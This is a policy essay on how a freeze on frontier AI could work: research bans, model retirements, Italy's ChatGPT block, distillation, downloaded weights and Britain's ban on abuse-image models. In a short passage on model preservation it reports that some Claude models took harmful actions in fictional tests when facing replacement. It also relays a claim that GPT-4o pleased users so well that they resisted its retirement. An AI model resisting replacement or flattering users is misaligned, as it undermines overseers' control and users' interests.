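Developers could also improve existing models during a freeze on training new ones. DeepSeek, for example, took a base model, the product of pretraining, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The result, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1 called R1-Zero, scored 71.0 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from the base model's 15.6 per cent. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the score rose to 86.7 per cent with no more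 training.

The reinforcement learning took about 4 per cent as much chip time as the pretraining. That proportion implies roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations, well below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, though the finished model's total was about four times the limit. A law would therefore allow this kind of improvement if it counted only new training, but not if it counted all the training the model had received.

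Tools can improve a model's performance without any change to its weights. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With web search and the ability to run code it scored 38.6 per cent, and a version that ran several copies of the model in parallel scored 44.4 per cent.

Broader measures suggest that these methods have become a main source of progress. Epoch AI estimates that early forms of training in step-by-step reasoning raised scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. The best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Part of that difference would be unavailable under a freeze, because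 developers were also building new base models.

Longer reasoning takes more computation, which a chip freeze would make harder to supply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the trend in science scores with the trend at a constant cost per test, and found that about half the improvement was associated with higher spending on running the models. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 on each task of a reasoning test. If a model reasons ten times as long on the same chips, it can answer only a tenth as many questions. People who keep their chips under a freeze could therefore get much better answers to a few hard problems, but not to everything at once.

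The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would ban further training of large models. Better tools and longer reasoning would probably remain legal if "system" in the bill means only the weights.

### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and "normally a bad idea". They propose one anyway because AI improves through both more computation and better methods, and limiting only one would let AI keep improving through the other. If methods kept getting more efficient, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. The treaty's inspectors would then have to monitor the public's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

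They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance like that, or an entirely different approach to AI that needed far less computation, could undermine a limit before governments had time to lower it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released. Under that test, a government deciding which models to exempt would have to consider how the people who have them could modify them. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, expects that a government would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse,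 since a government cannot make people forget a published method.

Under the treaty, countries would forbid work on more capable general models and on ways to evade inspection. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models.

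### Objections to a research ban

Ho's review gives a reason to think that number is too low. He believes much of the recent gain came from better training data, through filtering, examples written by other models, and exercises designed for particular skills. A ban only on new algorithms would not cover this work. A ban that also covered data would affect a large industry, including at least one supplier with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, and many people who do not think of themselves as AI researchers.

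Inspectors would also find better training methods harder to detect than large data centres, which are visible from outside, because a method can be a few pages of code. A similar problem led the SALT negotiators to count launchers instead of warheads. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments would be reluctant to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. But a secret programme would need some of a fairly small group of leading specialists, and rivals might notice if they disappeared.

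The same research can serve safe and dangerous purposes. A method that trains a chatbot with a third of the computation also saves a hospital money and electricity. Safety researchers often have to modify models, so a broad ban would obstruct the work the treaty is meant to allow time for.

The objection from scientific freedom rests partly on law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified and the United States has only signed, commits its members to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. American courts are also very reluctant to stop publication in advance. In 1979 the US government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. The case shows that a court may accept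 such a ban when the danger is extreme, but that the ban achieves little once several people know the secret.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that they could limit abuse by keeping the rules narrow, operating transparently and sharing control among several countries. They accept that a state could misuse the power to track researchers, but argue that letting one company or government build superintelligence would concentrate power far more. However, someone who thinks superintelligence is far off has little reason to accept the interviews and publication bans now.

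A narrower option is to regulate large experiments and the further training of powerful models, while leaving people free to think, write and publish. Inspectors could enforce this through the chips they already monitor. This option would miss ideas that work at small scale, so its value depends on how many important ideas work at that scale.

### How a freeze would slow the improvement

The threefold trend reflects years in which more and more researchers tested ideas on more and more chips. A freeze on research would remove the researchers' contribution, and a freeze on chips alone might remove part of it too.

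In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied the period from 2012 to 2023, when training became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient. The key innovations they tested in small experiments explained a gain of less than 10 times. Using other studies, they estimated that innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of 10, for a combined gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, especially the switch to the Transformer. In their tests, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the largest training run could no longer grow, this source of improvement would stop even if research continued.

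Discovering improvements also seems to require large computers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, found that the biggest past advances took large amounts of computation to develop and confirm. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have to choose between running such experiments and serving customers.

This evidence has gaps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the pattern to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho points out that models improved during the year before his review without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. A chip freeze would do less to slow that kind of progress.

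With 10 per cent of chips failing each year, total capability falls only if efficiency improves by less than about 11 per cent a year, because 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1. If a freeze on chips and research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the remaining chips could still do about two and a half times as much after three years as the full stock did at the start, compared with about 20 times at the threefold rate. Efficiency would probably keep improving for a while even under a strict research ban, as developers adopted methods that others had already found.

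AI models that do research could also keep the rate of improvement up. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would work much less well once models can automate research. Such models would run on the chips that a freeze leaves in place. The treaty is meant to take effect before anyone builds them. But METR found that AI use accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that some of the models a freeze would exempt today can already speed up research.

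## Hosted models: limiting or ending existing access

A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop everyone from using it within a day. All requests pass through the company's systems, so it only has to start refusing them, and it can do this without knowing who its customers are.

Excluding only some users is much harder than ending access for everyone. If a freeze exempts existing customers or bars people in one country, the provider has to know who is sending each request, and people who want access have a reason to mislead it.

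### What a provider can do

The mildest measure is to refuse new customers. Microsoft has done this with the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Once it deprecates a model, new customers cannot get it, but existing ones can keep using it until Microsoft retires it, according to the company's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*.

A provider can also withdraw a service from existing customers in stages. OpenAI is doing this with the service that lets customers fine-tune its models themselves. On 7 May 2026 it excluded organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use the resulting models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The July step was possible because a provider's records show which customers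 have stopped using a service. A gun law could not easily copy it, because officials can't see which owners have stopped using their guns.

Providers can restrict what a model may do and for whom. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved cybersecurity specialists, who may use them only for work that the system's owner has authorised, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A freeze could similarly leave a model available for translation and drafting but let only approved users use it for hacking. To enforce such a limit, the provider has to judge what each request is for, and it will sometimes be wrong.

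Identity checks make it harder for an excluded person to open an account under a false name. They also take away honest users' anonymity, and they don't stop an approved customer from sharing a password.

### How long models stay available

Providers already retire hosted models regularly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* list the retirement dates. Most model names include a date close to the release, so readers can estimate how long each model was available to businesses through the company's API.

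| Model | Date in its name | Access ends | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
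| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 |

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired 11 models dated 2024 or 2025, which had lasted 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. By comparison, the number of restricted firearms in Canada would take about 40 years to halve at its recent rate of decline.

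A freeze would probably slow these retirements. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly with their number. Without new models, it would have less need to free up computers, and customers would have nothing newer to move to. Old coal plants stayed open for a similar reason. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, the day it announced its pause on new releases, but it had scheduled that retirement two months earlier. Lawmakers who want existing models to disappear within a few years should therefore set the date themselves.

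The companies' notice periods would not prevent a faster shutdown. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before shutting down publicly released models, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most of its models. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, which would cover a legal ban, and a law could override Anthropic's promise.

A model may keep running elsewhere after its developer shuts it down. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated computers that keep a model running after its official shutdown. To end access, a law would have to cover everyone who hosts the model, including cloud companies that did not build it.

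### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Some Plus and Pro subscribers objected that they needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI then restored the model.

GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model (OpenAI 2026). By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. The share was probably higher among paying subscribers, who had asked for its return. Even 0.1 per cent of 100 million users would be 100,000 people.

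Unlike gun owners who ignore a deadline, these users had no way to keep the model. They could only try to persuade the company, which had commercial reasons to listen to paying customers. A legal ban would have prevented the company from giving in, so the protesters would have had to persuade lawmakers instead.

OpenAI says the complaints shaped its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and tone. Better replacements made the second withdrawal easier, but a freeze on new models would prevent such replacements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's view that the campaign was a sign of trouble, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If that is right, regulators may have good reason to withdraw some of the models that users would fight hardest to keep.

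### Retired models that still exist

Switching off a model leaves its weights intact. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models publicly available again one day.

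Anthropic gives several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic thinks making retirement less final might make such behaviour less likely. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

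Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app and others can apply for API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A regulator who counted retirements would therefore wrongly record this model as unavailable.

Anthropic could put preserved weights back into service, as Iran did with its stored centrifuges. A freeze meant to remove a dangerous model for good would have to require deletion, which would conflict with Anthropic's promise to keep the weights. If lawmakers are less sure that the model is dangerous, storing the weights lets them reverse a mistake and safety researchers keep studying the model. But someone might steal the weights, and the company's own staff could keep using the model unless the law also covered internal use.

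### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a large scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could estimate what Italian programmers had lost by comparing the two groups.

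Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Suppose the share of programmers active on a given day fell from 24 to 22 per cent in Italy and from 24 to 23 per cent elsewhere. One percentage point of Italy's fall probably had a cause common to all the countries, such as the approach of Easter, so the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of one point.

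Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", usually a bug report or a request for a change. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest ChatGPT had been giving beginners code whose faults they could not recognise, but say it may simply have distracted them.

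These results replaced a more dramatic finding in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). Among about 8,000 programmers, releases of finished software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

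A longer comparison, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It covered 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. During the block, Italians' productivity, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed, fell by 6.4 per cent, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 per cent more.

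The two studies' results differ for beginners, who lost the most productivity in Bonabi and colleagues' data. Their results for total output may be more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky's margin of error makes an immediate fall of 6 per cent in the share of programmers active each day unlikely, so a loss of that size probably built up over the following weeks. The comparison is rough, however, because the two teams measured output differently.

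Both sets of results probably understate the harm a similar block would do now. ChatGPT was about five months old, so companies had had little time to become dependent on it. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. A freeze that removed every strong model at once would leave programmers with weaker substitutes.

### Getting around the block

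Many Italians looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from trends elsewhere in the EU. The difference averaged 21 points over the week and had largely disappeared by the end, perhaps because people had found what they needed.

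Because searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, the researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides users' locations. In Italy, connections through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9 per cent, while connections through its public ones hardly changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, so nobody knows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which probably limited the number.

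If only one country adopts a freeze, users there will be able to get around it by using a VPN to reach models that are still available elsewhere. A VPN will not help if the provider retires a model worldwide, because the model is then unavailable wherever the user appears to be.

### Excluding users by age or country

Since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The rule covers accounts that children opened before it began. An exemption for existing users would have let most teenagers under 16 keep their accounts, and would have lasted until the youngest existing user turned 16.

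How well such a rule works depends on how many children's accounts remain, just as a gun buyback's success depends on how many guns remain. The number of accounts that platforms close is a poor measure of this, because one child may have several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age. Platforms also have to estimate ages, so they will close some adults' accounts and miss some children's. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it had to exclude children, but not if it had to retire a model for everyone.

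American AI companies have had similar problems when trying to exclude users in China. OpenAI blocked access to its advanced models there in July 2024. Chinese programmers "shrugged" and used open-weight models instead, at first mostly Meta's, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Within a year, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models that were among the world's best. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, says the absence of American products spurred this growth, but Tobin also describes a decade of heavy government funding, so the block was at most one cause. Some people in China still use ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs.

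Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies gained access through subsidiaries registered in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban that September to any organisation controlled by a company from an excluded region, wherever that organisation operates. It names majority ownership, direct or indirect, as one test of control. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers, so a company that hides its owners can still gain access.

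Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the accusations are right, the regional bans failed to keep out some of the customers they were most meant to exclude. The accusations don't show how much Anthropic's stricter rule helped, because some of the distillation may have happened before it.

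### Distillation

Distillation trains another model on a hosted model's answers, which can copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, published a warning about this with the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency. MeriTalk reported that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The alleged targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

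The agencies said the companies had gained unauthorised access and broken the American providers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). They also described teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. An identity check might catch a customer with a fake identity, but it would be less effective against a real subscriber whose colleagues use the same account.

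China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had openly distilled Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

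Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* notes that it is not illegal. But the charge of double standards does not address part of the complaint. The American providers restrict access to their models and say the Chinese companies got around the restrictions, whereas China encourages foreign companies to use its open-weight models. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

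Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into mainstream industry. This evidence doesn't depend on either government's word. It supports the American claim that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show that every company involved used false accounts.

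Even a small number of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using these to further train an Alibaba model. OpenAI had blocked access from China four months earlier, although the researchers may have had a legitimate route through another provider or country. A provider would struggle to distinguish 5,000 questions from a university from ordinary heavy use.

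Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful computers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But if a freeze stopped the strongest models from improving, their imitators would keep catching up for as long as access continued.

The copies may also be less safe than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios. A provider can block dangerous requests to its own model but can't control a model that someone else has trained on its answers.

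Shutting down the original model stops new distillation at once, but people keep the answers they have already collected. A long notice period would make this worse, as it did with Canada's handgun freeze, because anyone planning to train a rival could collect as many answers as possible before the cut-off date. For a model whose skills are dangerous to copy, a government could stop bulk use on the day it announces the ban and give ordinary customers longer to move their work elsewhere.

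## Downloaded weights

A developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot later switch the model off. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. A freeze on handguns or chips stops factories from adding to the stock, but anyone who has a model's weights can make another copy at home, and copies don't wear out.

Copying is quick even for very large models. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 67 minutes.

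### Why counting deletions doesn't work

Suppose 10,000 people have a copy of a model and a government persuades 99.9 per cent of them to delete it, leaving ten copies. If every holder gives one new person a copy each month, there will be 10,240 copies after ten months. A gun buyback that removed 99.9 per cent of a stock would leave a shortage that owners could not fix by copying, though no buyback has come close to removing that share.

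To remove a model, a government would have to eliminate every copy. If each copy has a 99 per cent chance of deletion, independently of the others, the chance that all n copies are deleted is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90 per cent for 10 copies, 37 per cent for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. A developer that notices a mistake within minutes might therefore be able to recall a model, but a recall after thousands of downloads would almost certainly fail. The real odds are worse, because the people who most want to keep a dangerous model are the least likely to delete it.

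### Falling use and lasting danger

Copies of a model can survive long after most people have stopped running it. The price of reaching a given test score has recently fallen about 13-fold a year, so an old model soon becomes an expensive way to do routine work, and heavy users have a strong reason to switch to a newer one.

How quickly people switch is hard to measure. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts, but a program that downloads the same model every time it starts can add thousands, and a company can run a saved copy for years without adding any. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, still had millions of downloads a month in 2025, long after much better models had become free. Many of those downloads probably came from automated tests and teaching exercises.

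Download counts don't show reliably how quickly people stop using a model, so the best available estimate of its half-life is a range based on assumptions. If half of the remaining users switched to other models every six months, one in 64 would be left after three years, and if half switched every year, one in eight would be. A model with ten million users would therefore have between about 156,000 and 1.25 million left. As with hosted models, a freeze on new releases would slow the switch, so the number left would be closer to the higher figure or above it.

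Falling use makes a model less dangerous only if harmful users also stop using it. A company switches to a newer model because it is cheaper or better, but a person planning a particular crime only needs a model that is good enough for it. Some harmful abilities lose value with age. A model that can exploit flaws in today's software becomes less useful to a hacker as companies fix those flaws. But a recipe for a poison will work as well in ten years as it does now, and so will a model that makes fake sexual images of a real person. People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

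An old open-weight model adds little danger if newer ones can do the same harm more easily, so removing it would achieve little. Under a freeze, the strongest exempt model would remain the strongest available, so it would not become obsolete in this way.

### What happened when websites removed models

Deleting a model from one web page can achieve little, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a large collection of web images used to train it included child sexual abuse material. They recommended that websites stop distributing versions without safeguards where feasible. In August 2024, Runway, a company that had helped develop the model, deleted it from its Hugging Face page. Programs that fetched the file from that page stopped working until their developers changed the address. Other people had already saved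 the model and soon put copies back on the same website.

Civitai, a website for sharing image models, tried a broader removal in May 2025, when it banned models made to imitate real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of Oxford had earlier counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, mostly on Civitai. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven was available on Hugging Face within two months of the ban, and people may have kept private copies of many more.

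A determined user needs only one working link, but removal still makes a model harder to find for people who would not look elsewhere. The Oxford researchers found that people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and a popular website with a search box and sample pictures made that easy. A website's business partners can also force a removal before any law does, as the payment companies' pressure on Civitai shows.

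### Britain's ban on models for making abuse images

Britain has gone further and banned possession of one kind of model. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. A tool can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so the ban covers bare weights as well as finished apps. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

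The possession ban was not yet in force in late August 2026, so prosecutors could not charge anyone under it. Under the Act's commencement section, ministers choose the start date for England and Wales, while the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department choose their own. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In October a government spokesperson said Britain was banning these models but gave no start date, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

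According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the ban targets people who adapt ordinary models to produce abuse images, for example by training them on such images or on pictures of a particular child, and does not criminalise AI developers. A general image model therefore stays legal even though someone could adapt it, and anyone who has one can make a new illegal model after the police seize the last one.

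Defendants have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was, or if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that developers otherwise can't check whether their models produce this material, because creating it is a crime even in a test.

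The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know that a file was such a model and promptly removes it on finding out. This gives operators a reason to act on complaints but less reason to search for illegal models themselves, since they commit no offence by storing models they don't know about.

### Copies acquired before the ban

The offence has no exemption for models that people acquired earlier. A ban on certain pornographic images in the same Act, which took effect on 6 November 2026, works the same way. The Ministry of Justice considers possession a continuing act, so anyone who still had a banned image that day could be committing an offence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. The law firm PCB Byrne, in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), advises people to delete such images no matter when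 they obtained them.

Ministers could still allow a grace period, because they can make transitional rules when they bring the ban on models into force. Holders already have months before the ban starts in which to delete their models or hide them. Unlike Canada's rifle owners, they have little claim to compensation, since the models are meant for making images that are already illegal.

Britain chose a weaker rule for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The government's summary of the Act lists making, adapting and supplying these tools as offences, but not possessing them. Someone who already has one can apparently keep it, as under a freeze, but using it to create intimate images of a real person without consent is a separate offence.

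### How police could find an illegal model

Police have no register of models and few ways to detect a model on a private computer. The Youth Justice Legal Centre notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that open image models work offline, where no company can monitor them. Under the new Act, border officers can make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares its files with a police database of known images. The scan won't recognise new images and isn't designed to look for models.

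Officials could add known models to such a database by recording each model's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. The delivery company DoorDash uses this property to check that nobody has tampered with the models it downloads. But the same property would let someone evade a police scan by making a trivial change to a model.

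Recent convictions have depended on other evidence. In the first English case over abuse images made with AI, a court sentenced the offender to 18 years in prison under existing laws, according to Childlight, a research institute on child abuse. The College of Policing, in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, says the man's chat messages were the most important data because they led investigators to the real children. UKNIP reports in *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* that police in Kent caught another man in 2026 because a court had ordered monitoring software on his phone after an earlier offence. He admitted offences involving images, not possession of a model.

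The ban on models will probably work in a similar way. Police who search a computer for abuse images will also be able to charge its owner over any model they find there, even if the owner has deleted the images. Police may also find sellers, because sellers have to advertise. According to the factsheet, offenders sell adapted models at a large profit, and one anonymous webpage linked to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse.

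A detective in the West Mercia force expects compliance with the separate ban on pornographic images to be hard to monitor, and the head of her unit wants police to concentrate on distributors, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report. Making or possessing AI abuse images was already a crime, yet the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. The number also depends on where the charity looks, but there is no sign that the existing ban has stopped production.

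A possession ban on a powerful general model would be harder to enforce. It would affect many more people, most of whom would have the model for lawful work, and police would see nothing obviously illegal in their ordinary use. The possession clause in the Sanders–Casar bill would face this problem in the United States.

American courts might also limit such a ban. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Constitution protects possessing AI-made abuse images at home if they depict no real person, as Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*. The judge seemed uneasy and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents. A court could treat weights differently from images because weights are also a working tool. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns that an outright ban on freely available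 Chinese models could conflict with free speech protections, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

### Chinese models in American companies

A government can reach large companies much more easily than it can reach private individuals. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The seven-month investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

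Airbnb told the committees it uses Alibaba models in customer support, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

How widely Americans use open-weight models is uncertain. In August 2026 about 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from the committees' report, which warns that such data could greatly understate total use because companies can also run the models on their own computers. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to try different models, so their choices don't show what share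 of all American AI use goes to Chinese models.

All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a provider's API. A company that used 100 billion tokens a month would pay $300,000 at $3 per million tokens, and $10,000 at a thirtieth of that price. The committees did not estimate the cost of running a model in-house, which includes chips, electricity and staff, so the saving there could be much smaller.

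Companies can also fine-tune downloaded weights on their own data. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of proprietary ones. A company that has the weights can keep using a model after its developer withdraws it, and can process private records without sending them to another firm. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairs acknowledged some advantages of open-weight models, including lower costs and less dependence on a few proprietary providers.

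### Why removal could take years

The chairs warned that removing Chinese models later would take years, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. How long it takes depends on how a company uses the model. A company that sends requests through a service such as OpenRouter may be able to choose another model in an afternoon, though it should then test the results. A company that has fine-tuned a model has to repeat that training on a new one. Any businesses that bought the fine-tuned model have to replace it too, and some may not know which model their software contains.

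Anysphere has told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, Mint reports in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Unlike most companies, it could turn to its owner's models. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops the Grok models and has involved Anysphere's staff in training them. Other companies would have to pay an outside supplier or find another open-weight model, much as American telephone companies had to replace Huawei equipment.

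The case for removal depends on how dangerous the models are. Uren criticises the committees' report as vague about this, because its warning of security problems that ordinary tests might not detect could apply to any AI system. DoorDash already treats the models' answers and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards. Uren sees a greater risk in American companies becoming dependent on cheap Chinese models that are good enough to drive American ones out of the market. Deleting existing copies would do little about this economic and strategic risk unless customers had something comparable to use.

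### Limits on government contractors

The committees' report recommends banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. It also recommends removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stopping companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These rules would expand an order, made public in October, that keeps DeepSeek's technology out of civilian agencies' systems.

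A contract rule avoids much of the difficulty of banning possession. The government knows who its contractors are, can require them to list the models they use, and can withhold payment from those that refuse. Companies may also drop a model from all their work to avoid running two systems. Chan and Daniel Remler, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, consider procurement rules more workable than a general ban. Remler warns that acting against Chinese models could harm start-ups that depend on them.

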